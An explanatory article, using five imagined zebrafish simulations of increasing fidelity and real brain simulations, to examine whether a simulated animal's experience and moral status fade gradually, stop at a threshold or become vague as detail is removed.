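# Graded and threshold views of how a simulated organism's moral status depends on the detail of the simulation

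## What it means to simulate an animal in more or less detail

A simulated organism is a computer model of a living thing, usually an animal, that reproduces some of its behavior or internal workings. Neuroscientists build such models to study nervous systems, and the models vary widely in fidelity, meaning how much of the organism's structure and workings they reproduce. One simulated fish might track the electrical currents in every branch of every nerve cell. Another might be a page of instructions for steering a fish-shaped object around a screen. Some philosophers hold that a detailed enough simulation of an animal would feel things, as the animal does, and that it would then matter how we treat it. They need to explain whether and how the simulation's feelings and moral status would change as detail is removed.

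### One fish at five levels

The larval zebrafish is a convenient example. Five days after fertilization it is transparent, a few millimetres long, and has about 100,000 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes its varied behaviour. When the whole visible scene drifts, the larva swims to keep its place. When something taps the tank, it bends into a C and darts off. It also learns to avoid places where it has had electric shocks. Suppose that five programmers each simulate this fish, including its body and tank, and that all five simulations reproduce these behaviours well enough to fool someone watching the screen, but differ in their internal workings.

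The level 1 fish consists of hand-written rules. If the scene drifts left, the fish turns left and swims until the drift stops. If the water shakes, it turns sharply and sprints. Each shock adds one to the danger score of the square of the tank where it occurs, and the fish steers around squares with high scores. The program reproduces only the behaviours its author thought to include. Its memory of a shock is a number in a table, and no part of the program corresponds to any neuron or group of neurons in a real fish.

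At level 2, a trained controller replaces the rules. The programmer sets up an artificial neural network, a web of simple connected units, and an automatic procedure adjusts the connections until the virtual body moves as real larvae do. Vaxenburg and colleagues simulated a fruit fly this way in 2025, with a body of 67 segments that walks, flies and turns abruptly in the air. Training can capture regularities of movement that nobody would have thought to write down. But the network does not reproduce the animal's brain, because its units resemble neurons only loosely and do not correspond to particular cells in the animal.

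Level 3 is the crudest of the five levels that includes anything of the fish's own nervous system. It is a network in which each node stands for many similar neurons and carries one changing number, their average firing rate. One such model is simZFish, which Liu and colleagues built from recordings of 3,070 neurons in 12 larvae and Zanichelli and colleagues also describe. It can hold its place in moving water by sight alone, both on screen and as a physical robot. The model preserves which populations drive which, but it loses a lot of detail by leaving out the individual cells. A population of 100 neurons, each either firing or silent at a given instant, has 2^100 possible patterns of activity, or about 10^30, but their average can take only 101 values.

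Level 4 restores the single neurons and wires them according to a connectome, a map of which neuron connects to which. One of the simplest ways to model a spiking neuron is "leaky integrate-and-fire", which tracks a single quantity, the voltage *u* across the cell's membrane:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I

Here *I* is the current arriving from other neurons, *R* is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how fast the voltage leaks back towards its resting value. When the voltage *u* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, its voltage resets, and every downstream neuron receives an input whose size depends on the connection. This simulated fish has a counterpart for each cell and connection in the original and preserves the timing of spikes, but its neurons are points with no shape or internal chemistry. Nobody could build it in September 2025, because people were still correcting the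 zebrafish's wiring map.

Level 5 restores the neurons' branches and chemistry. The programmer divides each cell into compartments, with current flowing between neighbouring ones. In each compartment, equations that Hodgkin and Huxley devised in 1952 describe the opening and closing of the channels that let ions through the membrane. The model can also include neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. It still leaves out the motion of individual molecules. Atom-level simulations can cover at most a few microseconds of an ion channel's activity, so even the most detailed fish simulation that anyone could hope to run soon would be a simplification.

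Going from level 5 to level 4, or from level 4 to level 3, is coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed model with a simpler one that merges parts and states, as when a population of cells is averaged, or drops them, as when the neuromodulators are left out. Each part that remains still stands for something in the fish. The models below level 3, the trained controller and the hand-written rules, reproduce the fish's behaviour without representing any parts of its nervous system, even merged ones. The step from level 3 to level 2 is therefore especially important for views on which experience depends on what goes on inside an animal.

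### Simulations that exist

Real simulations of nervous systems are less evenly detailed than the imaginary fish. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 300 neurons, and BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates 136 of them at level 5, with 14 types of ion channel and compartments less than two micrometres long. Its virtual body has 96 muscles and moves in a realistic zigzag as it follows a chemical trail. But BAAIWorm leaves out the worm's other neurons and all its neuropeptides. The worm's genome encodes over 300 of these small signalling molecules, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that took account of them.

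By contrast, Shiu and colleagues simulated nearly the whole fruit fly brain at level 4 in 2024. Their model has about 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses (contacts through which one neuron acts on another), and a single adjustable number scales the strength of every synapse. The model agreed with experiment on 91 per cent of 164 predictions, mainly about feeding and grooming. It has no body and no gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, and dopamine and serotonin only excite them.

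The newest fly work adds the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) starts from a map of one female fly's brain and cord and produces behaviour from it without training. *The cyborg fly* (2026), in which the fly's reflexes still worked after the switch to engineered actuators, cites two more simulations of the whole central nervous system from the same year and a paper on whether a worm's brain can control a fly's body. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) combines levels 2 and 4 by building the wiring map of the fly's brain into the controller of a simulated body.

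The most notable simulation of a mammal's brain is a level 5 simulation of a mouse's cortex, the brain's outer layer. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, with ions flowing and voltages fluctuating in the many compartments of each tree-shaped cell. ScienceAlert's *Supercomputer creates one of the most realistic virtual brains ever seen* puts the whole mouse brain at roughly 70 million neurons, so the simulation omits about 60 million, all those outside the cortex.

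Fidelity therefore has several dimensions. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models separately on the accuracy of their wiring, the share of neurons they include, the variety of cell types, the capacity of connections to change, the detail of each neuron, neuromodulation and resolution in time, and they found no model that scores highly on all of them. The mouse cortex model has more detailed cells than the fly brain model but is less complete. The five fish don't show this because they lose detail in a fixed order. This simplification does little harm as long as one remembers that a simulation could be detailed in respects that make no difference to experience and crude in those that do.

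### What might be lost with the detail

If the living larva feels the shock, then there is something it is like to be that larva. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, or simply experience. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A creature that experienced colours but never felt good or bad would have experience without sentience. A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake. Hurting a neighbour's goldfish wrongs the neighbour, and if the goldfish has moral status, it wrongs the goldfish too. Bradley and Saad (2025) use the same idea in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* when they write of systems that "merit moral consideration in their own right".

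Moral weight is how much an individual's interests count compared with those of a reference individual, such as a human or the original animal. Two creatures can both have moral status even if one has a thousandth of the other's moral weight.

Much of the argument depends on the term "functional organization", which Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines as the abstract pattern of causal interaction among a system's components, and perhaps between those components and the system's inputs and outputs. Specifying a functional organization means listing the components and their possible states, then stating how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the component states. The specification doesn't include what the components are made of, so a set of silicon chips could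 in principle have the same organization as a set of neurons.

A single system has many functional organizations at once, depending on how finely one divides it, so asking whether a simulation has "the same functional organization" as an animal requires specifying a level of detail. Chalmers points out that one could treat a brain as just two components, its hemispheres. A zebrafish larva can be treated as a network of populations, of 100,000 cells, or of all the compartments in those cells. A well-made level 3 fish matches the animal's organization at the level of populations but nothing finer, while a well-made level 4 fish matches it cell by cell.

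Chalmers goes on to defend the principle that any system sharing a conscious system's organization at a fine enough grain has experiences of exactly the same kind. The grain is fine enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the neural level is probably fine enough for a brain, and that a coarser level might be too. To argue for the principle, he imagines replacing neurons with chips a few at a time while keeping the organization intact. The cruder simulated fish don't preserve that organization. The principle implies that a good enough copy feels what the original feels, but it leaves open what, if anything, a less detailed copy feels.

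In neuroscience, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, from a simulation, which need only reproduce the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that it was missing. But even an emulation matches the brain only "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", and the definition does not specify which level to choose. Tomasik (2013), who thinks that the right algorithm is what makes a mind worth caring about, raises the same problem in a later addition to his essay. He asks whether a computer simulation of his brain fails to count because it omits quantum mechanics at the level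 of atoms, and whether a tiny model of the brain's general behaviour counts although it contains no neurons.

### Fading, stopping or becoming indefinite

Suppose the level 5 fish feels the shock. Some philosophers would deny that any simulation could feel it, because they think experience requires the right biochemistry. Everyone else has to say what happens to the fish's experience as we remove the branches, average the cells and finally remove the brain. On the threshold view, experience begins at a definite level of fidelity, so as we remove detail, there is a last fish that feels something, and the next feels nothing. On the graded view, experience increases continuously with fidelity. On the vague-boundary view, for some fish, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that they have experience, much as some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald.

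The same three answers are available for moral status, and a person's answer can differ from the one they give for experience. For example, they could think that experience is all or nothing but that the moral weight of those who have it comes in degrees.

Probably few people will build level 5 fish, because detail takes a lot of computation, so the choice matters more than it would if everyone did. An ordinary laptop could run thousands of level 1 fish. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, an integrate-and-fire neuron takes about 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, and a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. At a thousand operations for each of five compartments, one level 5 neuron takes as much computation as 125 to 1,250 level 4 neurons, not counting synapses, and highly detailed models could need hundreds of compartments per cell.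 For a human brain, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) give estimates from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending on the level of detail. A simulation of the mouse cortex occupied Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025) reports that one second of cortical activity still took about 32 seconds to compute.

Tomasik concluded that simulations that follow every particle need so much computing that almost all simulations will probably be more abstract. The same reasoning applies to the other levels of detail. Cheaper computing need not change this, since the money saved could be used to run either one more detailed fish or a much larger shoal of crude ones. Detailed simulations also require more knowledge. A level 5 fish needs measurements of channels and connections that nobody yet has for the whole animal, whereas a competent programmer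 could write the level 1 fish in an afternoon. Bradley and Saad similarly think that fine-grained emulations of the human brain may be decades away, if they ever come, and that some coarse-grained ones might arrive sooner. So if simulated animals ever become numerous, most of them will probably be crude, and the three views disagree about the moral status of crude simulations.

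## Five things that "experience comes in degrees" can mean

Each node of the level 3 fish carries the average firing rate of a population of neurons. Suppose the programmer gives this fish a simulated electric shock, and it flees. Someone who believes experience comes in degrees might say the fish feels the shock a little. This could mean that the shock feels faint or simple, that the fish is less conscious than a living larva, that there is no fact about whether it feels the shock, that less than one whole experience of a shock takes place, or that the speaker doubts whether the fish feels anything. None of these claims follows from the others, and they give different reasons for caring about the fish.

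### Five claims about the level 3 fish

Nobody disputes that experiences differ in intensity and richness. A toothache can be mild or severe, and the view from a hilltop has more in it than the view of a blank wall. Applied to the level 3 fish, this would mean that the shock feels weaker or simpler than it would to a larva. If experience depends on the activity of populations, averaging gives some reason to expect a simpler experience. A population's average has far fewer possible values than its pattern of firing, so the model has fewer states to represent where a shock struck or how it differed from the last one. There is little reason to expect a weaker experience, because the average is highest when every neuron in the population fires, so a strong signal stays strong after averaging. The level 3 fish could therefore have only a few kinds of pain, and some of them could be severe.

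The claim that the level 3 fish is less conscious than a larva means that it has less of whatever makes a creature feel anything at all. This doesn't follow from its experiences being weaker or simpler. The philosopher Andrew Lee, in *The Light & the Room*, observes that trees differ in height, age and number of leaves, yet no tree is more of a tree than another. People also confuse the claim with one about access consciousness, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes from phenomenal consciousness. A mental state is access-conscious if its information is available across the system for reasoning, reporting or guiding action. A coarse-grained fish could make its information available to fewer of its processes and still feel as much as before.

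If "conscious" is a vague word and the level 3 fish is a borderline case, there is no definite answer to whether it feels the shock. It would then be wrong to say that the fish feels the shock slightly, because, as Lee puts it, "even the dimmest light is determinately on". A patient coming round from an anaesthetic, for example, definitely feels groggy. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, defends the existence of borderline cases, but does not count experiences that merely have vague contents, such as picturing a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles. Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and zombies*, accepts that it can be vague whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle, but such a sensation is still an experience, so it is not a borderline case of consciousness.

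The quantity of experience is the number of instances of it. If two computers run the same level 3 fish, there may be two experiences of the shock, each no more intense than it would have been alone. Nick Bostrom has argued that this number can be fractional, and *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* raises the possibility of 7/8 or 1.34 conscious subjects. On such a view, the shock might feel to the level 3 fish exactly as it does to a larva, with the same severity and detail, even though only part of one such experience occurs.

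Doubt about whether the fish feels anything is a state of the person doubting, not of the fish. Lee notes that people sometimes use "borderline consciousness" for coma patients when they only mean that they can't tell whether the patient is conscious. Someone who is 10 per cent confident that the level 3 fish feels the shock may also think that, if it does, the pain is as bad as a larva's. The word "degree" makes it easy to confuse how confident someone is that a thing is conscious with how conscious it is. In Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness*, a sentence about machines with "arbitrarily high degrees of consciousness" comes just before one about Chalmers's "25% degree of confidence".

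The difference between weaker pain and a lower chance of pain is clearer with large numbers. If a million identical level 3 fish are each shocked once, and each feels a tenth as much pain as a larva, a million lesser pains certainly occur. If there is instead a 10 per cent chance that such fish feel what larvae feel, and a 90 per cent chance that they feel nothing, either a million full-strength pains occur or none do. The expected total is equivalent to 100,000 full-strength pains in both cases, but only in the second could we later learn that the shocks had been harmless.

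### Having more of what makes a creature feel

The common metaphor that a conscious creature has the lights on inside helps explain Lee's account of what it would mean for one creature to be more conscious than another. Lee thinks the metaphor is a good one that can be read in two ways. Consciousness could be the light, which he calls subjectivity and defines as what makes an entity feel some way at all. Or it could be the whole lit room, which he calls phenomenal character, the way it feels to be that entity. A creature has one if and only if it has the other. But two creatures could be alike in subjectivity and have very different experiences, just as two rooms with exactly the same lighting can contain different furniture.

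If experience is like light in a room, it makes sense to ask whether the light is brighter in one creature than in another, but much less sense to ask whether one room is "greater" than another. The room's size is not a good measure of consciousness, because an unlit room also has a size, so a creature that felt nothing would count as conscious to some degree.

Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, analyzes which graded properties count as degrees of consciousness. His basic idea, as he puts it in the essay on the metaphor, is that one creature is more conscious than another if it has more of whatever consciousness is. To apply this to a theory, one finds the property that, on that theory, makes a creature feel anything at all, and asks whether a creature can have more or less of it. The complexity of an experience comes in degrees but usually fails this test, because few theories hold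 that complexity is what makes something an experience.

Integrated information theory accommodates degrees of consciousness most easily. It equates consciousness with Φ, a measure of how much more causal structure a system has as a whole than its parts have separately. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (Páleník 2024) describes it as the only major theory in which a "quantity of consciousness" features prominently, although a high Φ means one very conscious system, not several experiences. Other theories need more interpretation. On global workspace theory, a creature is conscious if it has a central system whose information many other systems, such as memory and reasoning, can use. A central system that serves more of them might count as more of a workspace. On higher-order theory, consciousness consists in having mental states that represent other mental states,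 so the question is whether this inner awareness can be greater or smaller.

Lee concludes that most theories of consciousness entail that it comes in degrees. Whether it does depends on which theory is correct, and nobody knows that yet.

Even if consciousness comes in degrees, the level 3 fish might not have less of it than the more detailed fish. Averaging preserves which populations drive which, so a workspace made of populations could survive it. In integrated information theory, Φ is a property of a physical system, here the computer. A computer might have much the same Φ whether it ran the level 3 fish or the level 5 fish. Páleník reports that one of the theory's developers accepts that a simple grid of logic gates can have an arbitrarily large Φ while processing nothing.

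### Ranking conscious creatures

Doctors rank states of consciousness from deep coma at the bottom to ordinary alertness at the top, with conditions such as the minimally conscious state in between. In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Bayne, Hohwy and Owen argued that no single scale can order an organism's overall conscious conditions, or global states, because they differ in several ways at once. They differ in which contents can enter experience, so that a sedated person may perceive only fragments, and in how far the person can use those contents to report things or act on purpose. If one state is higher in one respect and lower in another, neither is simply more conscious. Bayne and Carter later applied the argument to psychedelic drugs, which tend to make perception and imagination more vivid while impairing attention and volition.

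Evidence from patients gives the objection some support. According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, a 2025 review, states such as coma, sleep and wakefulness are not different settings of a single neural mechanism, and each patient has unique characteristics. A convenient clinical scale may therefore combine several different things.

Lee replies that a property can have many dimensions and still come in degrees. Health depends on both cholesterol and blood pressure. If one person has healthier cholesterol and another has healthier blood pressure, it may be impossible to say who is healthier, but someone who does better on every measure is healthier. Similarly, some pairs of conscious states could have a definite order even if others did not. Páleník also reports Lee's discussion of a more troublesome possibility, that consciousness varies along a very large number of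 dimensions. Hardly any two states would then differ in the same direction on all of them, so hardly any could be ordered. This is a problem only if all those dimensions affect how conscious a creature is. Phenomenal character certainly varies in countless ways, since each part of the visual field can have its own colour, but Lee thinks subjectivity may vary in only a few ways, or in one.

A fish and its own coarse-grained copy should be easier to rank than simulations of two different animals. Averaging a population removes possible contents and adds few, if any, so the copy will probably match the original or fall below it in most respects. But if detailed cells and a complete brain both matter to consciousness, there may be no answer to whether the mouse cortex simulation or the fly brain simulation would be more conscious.

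Another argument against degrees assumes that there is always a definite fact about whether a creature is conscious. Carruthers writes in *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020) that "Any given mental state is either phenomenally conscious or it isn't", and adds that talk of degrees makes no sense. The conclusion doesn't follow. Lee compares consciousness with mass. Everything either has mass or lacks it, yet some things have more mass than others. Birch also separates the two ideas in *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness*, a reply to Carruthers. He objects that Carruthers assumes future science won't overturn the intuition against degrees, but expects us to give up the intuition that there is always a definite fact.

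Some critics think that "more conscious" is a misuse of words, like calling one number "more prime" than another. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, argue that "conscious", in the phenomenal sense, is sometimes a gradable adjective, one that allows phrases such as "slightly" and "more than". They classify it as a minimal-standard adjective, like "wet", which applies to a towel with any water on it, and unlike "tall", which doesn't apply to everyone who has some height. If "conscious" works like "wet", a slightly conscious fish is conscious. They also respond to the objection that phrases built on "what it's like" resist comparison, since it sounds wrong to say that there is "more something it is like" to be a dog than to be a shrimp. If they are right, it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others, but grammar alone can't show that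 any of them are.

### Experience plotted against fidelity

Imagine turning the level 4 fish into the level 3 fish in small steps. Combining its roughly 100,000 neurons into 1,000 populations of 100 takes 99,000 merges, each reducing the number of nodes by one. Let E(n) be how conscious the fish is after n merges, on a scale where the level 4 fish scores 1 and a fish that feels nothing scores 0. This assumes that the level 4 fish is conscious and that one number can measure how conscious a fish is. If a curve needs a point where experience ends, suppose it is the 60,000th merge.

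The simplest curve is a step. E(n) stays at 1 for the first 59,999 merges, and the next one takes it to 0.

Experience could also appear suddenly and then grow as detail increases. As merges remove detail, E(n) might fall gradually from 1 to 0.3 and then drop to 0 at the 60,000th merge. A workspace theory could imply this pattern if a workspace had to reach some minimum size to exist but could grow beyond it.

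A slope that starts from zero has no such jump. For example:

E(n) = 1 − n/60,000 for n up to 60,000, and E(n) = 0 after that

Each of the first 60,000 merges removes one sixty-thousandth of the original amount, but this curve still has a boundary. After 59,999 merges the fish scores 1/60,000, so it is conscious by the minimal standard. After one more merge it scores zero, and there is nothing it is like to be the fish. Any curve that starts above zero and reaches zero has such a boundary, because some fish in the series must be the first to score exactly zero.

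A curve can therefore be graded, meaning that it has no jumps, and still have a sharp boundary, meaning that there are no indefinite cases. Simon argues for a sharp boundary but allows that consciousness may come in degrees of intensity. He compares it to a light, which can be brighter or dimmer but is on if it gives any light at all. He denies that the statement "this creature is conscious" can be true to a degree.

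The size of the jump matters to anyone trying to keep simulations just below the boundary. If they stop one merge too soon, the fish is fully conscious on the step curve, but has a sixty-thousandth of the original consciousness on the slope that starts from zero.

On another possible curve, experience keeps falling but never reaches zero. The level 3 fish might score 0.1 and the cruder fish still less. Veit and Huebner (2026), in *Drawing the Boundaries of Animal Sentience*, question the assumption that a clear line separates sentient animals from the rest. They note that Descartes, in a letter of 1646, considered a view like this, on which all animals are sentient and differences in sentience depend on biological complexity. He rejected it because it would attribute minimal sentience to oysters and sponges. Anyone who extended the curve to every simulated fish would have to accept the stranger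 claim that the level 1 fish feels something when it adds one to a danger score.

If the boundary is blurred, no single curve is correct. The fish might definitely be conscious for the first 50,000 merges and definitely not conscious after 70,000, with no fact about whether it is conscious in between. The boundary can be blurred whether experience ends in a step or declines along a slope. In the step case, there may be many acceptable ways to make "conscious" precise, with experience stopping abruptly at a different merge under each.

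All these curves follow one route from the detailed fish to the crude one. Because fidelity has several dimensions, a programmer who started from level 5 and removed the neuromodulators before merging any neurons might reach the boundary at a different point. The curves also assume that experience never increases as detail is lost, which some theories don't guarantee. Under integrated information theory, if engineers built each fish as a physical circuit, a coarser circuit could have a higher Φ than a more detailed one.

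Credence that a simulated fish is conscious can fall gradually as the simulation gets cruder even if experience ends all at once, so growing doubt is no evidence that experience fades. Suppose someone is certain that a single merge between level 4 and level 3 ends the fish's experience completely, and thinks each of the 99,000 merges is equally likely to be the one. Their credence that the fish is still conscious after n merges is 1 − n/99,000. It falls in a straight line and reaches 50 per cent after 49,500 merges, although they are sure that the fish at that point feels either everything the level 4 fish feels or nothing.

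## Arguments that experience is either present or absent

Many philosophers think that experience has no borderline cases. If they are right, and the level 4 fish feels the shock but the level 3 fish doesn't, then one of the 99,000 merges between them must take the fish from feeling something to feeling nothing, although each merge only combines two nodes of a large network. Some philosophers defend the view by appealing to what people can and can't conceive. Others look for a physical mechanism that could switch experience off.

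### The dim light

The comparison of experience to a light, which is on even when dim, fits what we can imagine. If we imagine our visual field shrinking to a grey dot that then goes out, there seems to be no stage at which we half-see the dot. Imagining a slow awakening gives the same result, which Schwitzgebel describes as nothing, nothing, nothing, and then something.

This intuition becomes an argument if we add a premise about imagination. If borderline experience were possible, we could imagine what it would be like to have it. But if we can imagine a state from the inside, there is something it is like to be in that state, so it is definitely an experience. Borderline experience is therefore impossible.

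Schwitzgebel finds this somewhat persuasive but thinks it is illegitimate to demand that we imagine a borderline case from the inside. A borderline state isn't definitely like anything, so nobody could imagine what it is definitely like. He compares the demand to looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only definitely bald men, a search that would fail however many borderline bald men there were. We can still conceive of borderline experience without imagining it, as whatever lies between the clear cases, much as a schoolchild can learn to use imaginary numbers without being able to picture 3i of anything.

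A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Michael Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* suggests another reason why the attempt to imagine a borderline experience fails. Thomas Nagel observed that we imagine an experience sympathetically by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it. A state resembling a borderline experience would presumably be borderline too, so the attempt could at best half succeed. If so, borderline cases would seem unimaginable whether or not they existed, and the dim-light intuition is poor evidence about the simulated fish.

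Schwitzgebel accepts that the demand would be fair if there were an independent reason to think borderline experience must be imaginable. Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have each tried to give such a reason.

### Antony's missing series

In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), Antony sets out four necessary conditions for conceiving borderline cases of anything, and argues that the concept of a conscious state can't meet some of them. As Schwitzgebel explains the conditions, someone who has mastered a vague concept can conceive of clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases, and can arrange them in a series in which their parts or properties change gradually. This is easy for baldness, because one can imagine a row of men with less and less hair.

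Consciousness, like baldness, has clear cases and clear non-cases. A headache is conscious, and the processes that keep a walker balanced usually aren't. But according to Antony, no property varies gradually between the two the way the amount of hair varies between bald and not bald. Having a point of view can't be that property, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. Physical or functional structure can't be either, because the concept of consciousness is neutral about what consciousness is. Materialists and dualists share the concept even though they disagree about whether experience is physical.

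The merged fish look like the series that Antony says is missing. There are 99,001 of them, including the two at the ends, and each differs only slightly from the next. Antony could reply that they form a series of networks, and that the number of nodes is not part of the concept of experience in the way that the amount of hair is part of the concept of baldness.

Simon agrees with Antony's conclusion but not with this argument for it. He points out that someone could think the concept of consciousness requires a conscious being to be functionally complex. A series of ever simpler fish would then meet Antony's conditions. He also finds the conditions too weak as stated, because a series could meet them merely by containing things that exist. He thinks Antony intends stricter conditions, but cites Brogaard's objection that these would imply that even "bald" isn't vague.

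Schwitzgebel replies that we may not have fully mastered the concept of consciousness. People in 1500 had the concepts of gold and of being alive, but they might not have known that the difference between lead and gold is fairly sharp, or that life comes closer to being a matter of degree. Their words still referred to gold and living things. Antony himself suggests that our concept of consciousness might become graded as knowledge improves. His argument therefore concerns our current concept, and it would be risky to infer from it whether a fish's consciousness is all or nothing.

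A defender of Antony might add that one bald man can be closer to the borderline than another, while all conscious states seem equally far from it. Schwitzgebel answers that some vague concepts also have clear cases that seem equally far from the borderline. Cars, motorcycles and buses all seem to be fully vehicles, none nearer the borderline than the others, but a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline vehicle.

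### Simon's argument from zombies

Simon starts from a general claim about vagueness, which he calls the Positive Characterization Thesis. On this thesis, every borderline case fits some description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, a man who is five foot ten is a borderline case of "tall" among European men of ordinary size, and his height shows why. The description "borderline case of 'tall'" doesn't count, because it doesn't explain why he is borderline.

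Simon combines this with the familiar claim that zombies are conceivable. A zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious being but has no experience. Zombies are conceivable if nobody could rule them out by reasoning from the physical facts alone.

1. Every borderline case fits a description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline.
2. If a physical description did this for "conscious", someone who knew the description and the rules for using the word could deduce that the creature was not definitely a zombie.
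3. Nobody could deduce this from a physical description, because zombies are conceivable.
4. No other kind of description shows why a case of consciousness is borderline.
5. Therefore consciousness has no borderline cases.

Simon's third premise covers descriptions of structure and behaviour over time as well as descriptions of matter, and he applies it to series of systems with less and less functional complexity. Someone could read the whole program of the fish after 60,000 merges, know every rule for using the word "conscious", and still be unable to rule out that the fish definitely felt nothing. So on Simon's view, the program can't make the fish a borderline case.

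He defends the fourth premise by elimination. One might describe a patient who definitely feels either pain or nothing, but for whom it is vague which. This only moves the problem to the word "pain". Or one might describe someone who hears fainter and fainter sounds through headphones until she is unsure whether she has heard anything. But her experience of the sounds could stop at an exact point, even if no one knows where it is.

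Simon allows one exception, based on Russellian monism. On this view, physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter, which also has an inner nature that helps to explain experience. If people understood that inner nature, they might find borderline cases of experience that nobody can describe today.

The first premise is probably the weakest. Schwitzgebel objects that Simon, like Antony, moves too quickly from our inability to describe borderline cases to the conclusion that there aren't any. Science has no settled theory of consciousness, so it is unsurprising that nobody can identify a borderline case and explain what makes it one. Simon does accept that competent speakers can disagree about whether a mixture of water and a lookalike liquid is borderline water. But he thinks that the rules for using "water" settle the question, even if nobody is sure what those rules are,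 and that "conscious" has too few rules connecting it to physical facts. If so, this shortage of rules could explain why we find no borderline cases.

Geoffrey Hall, in *Is Consciousness Vague?*, criticizes both Antony and Simon using the logic of vagueness and its relation to knowledge. According to the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his idea is that vagueness in consciousness might extend to knowledge of it, preventing definite knowledge of borderline cases. For example, if it is vague whether a patient feels anything, it could also be vague whether anyone knows what state she is in. Borderline cases might then be common without anyone definitely knowing of one.

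Simon acknowledges that his conclusion creates a problem for the leading theories of consciousness. They define consciousness in vague terms, such as the wide availability of information, so if consciousness is sharp, they can be at most approximately correct. He does not offer materialists a way to choose the one precise physical property that would mark the boundary. Chalmers finds zombies conceivable but believes that the laws of nature rule them out. Anyone who shares this view, accepts Simon's argument, and thinks that experience ends somewhere among the merged fish needs a law precise enough to distinguish the fish after 59,999 merges from the fish after 60,000.

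### Tye's two kinds of consciousness

Tye once held that consciousness is vague, as Schwitzgebel recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), a blog post about Tye's book. In the book, Tye presents a paradox. If experience depends on physical states that come in degrees, it should have borderline cases, yet he thinks we can't conceive of any. He tries to resolve this by dividing consciousness into a basic element, which has no borderline cases, and the richer consciousness of humans and animals.

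Tye calls the basic element consciousness*. It has no content, and it is sharp because every fundamental particle has it, which leaves no line to draw between particles that have it and particles that lack it. A rock consists of conscious* particles but feels nothing as a whole. Consciousness* passes from the particles to a larger system only when the system has representations that are "poised" to guide action and deliberation. Tye compares this to a play whose acts are all elegant but which may or may not be elegant as a whole, depending on how the author has put the acts together. When consciousness* reaches a representation, its content determines what the experience is like, so a representation of something red produces an experience of red.

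Tye admits that it can be vague whether a representation is poised. Schwitzgebel takes this to mean that, on Tye's view, it can be indeterminate whether an animal is conscious, so the sharpness of consciousness* does not produce a sharp boundary between fish that are conscious and fish that aren't. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews instead takes Tye to hold that the transfer of consciousness* is always sharp, and objects that this makes it arbitrary which borderline arrangements receive it. Tye makes the same complaint about physicalists who draw a sharp line.

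The reviewer thinks Tye should have considered more seriously whether consciousness is vague. In the nineteenth century, many people would have denied that life could have borderline cases, because they thought living things contained a vital force. People now accept viruses as borderline cases. Tye answers that a similar change in our concept of consciousness would have the absurd implication that experience had never existed. But people could stop believing that experience involves an extra non-physical ingredient and still believe that they have experiences.

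Tye's theory focuses on what a simulation represents rather than how many neurons it includes. The computers that run the five fish all consist of conscious* particles, so any difference between the fish must lie in their representations. In the level 3 fish, the activity of some populations represents the drifting scene and steers the body. Even the level 1 fish has a danger score that guides its movements, although it does nothing like deliberation. If guiding action were enough for consciousness, Tye's boundary might lie below all the merges, or the crudest fish might be conscious.

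### Ignition

A sharp boundary between experience and its absence would be more plausible if some physical process changed abruptly there, the way water cools steadily and then freezes. The best-known candidate for such a change in the brain is ignition, a concept from global workspace theory.

In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel explains ignition with the honk of a distant car. A person absorbed in a book doesn't attend to the honk, so the information stays in her auditory system and, according to the theory, she doesn't experience it. If she attends to it, the information ignites and enters the workspace, so she can report it, remember it and plan around it. In the standard version of the theory, Stanislas Dehaene's, information ignites either completely or not at all.

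Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, show how this could happen without any gap in the laws of nature. They simulated a macaque's cortex during a task that requires detecting a stimulus. Ignition arose from a bifurcation, a point at which a small change alters the set of states a system can settle into. The model represents connected regions of cortex rather than every cell in them, so its detail is closer to that of the level 3 fish than to that of level 4. Averaging therefore need not remove an abrupt switch. The model also depends on how two types of receptor vary across the cortex, a chemical detail that the level 4 fish leaves out.

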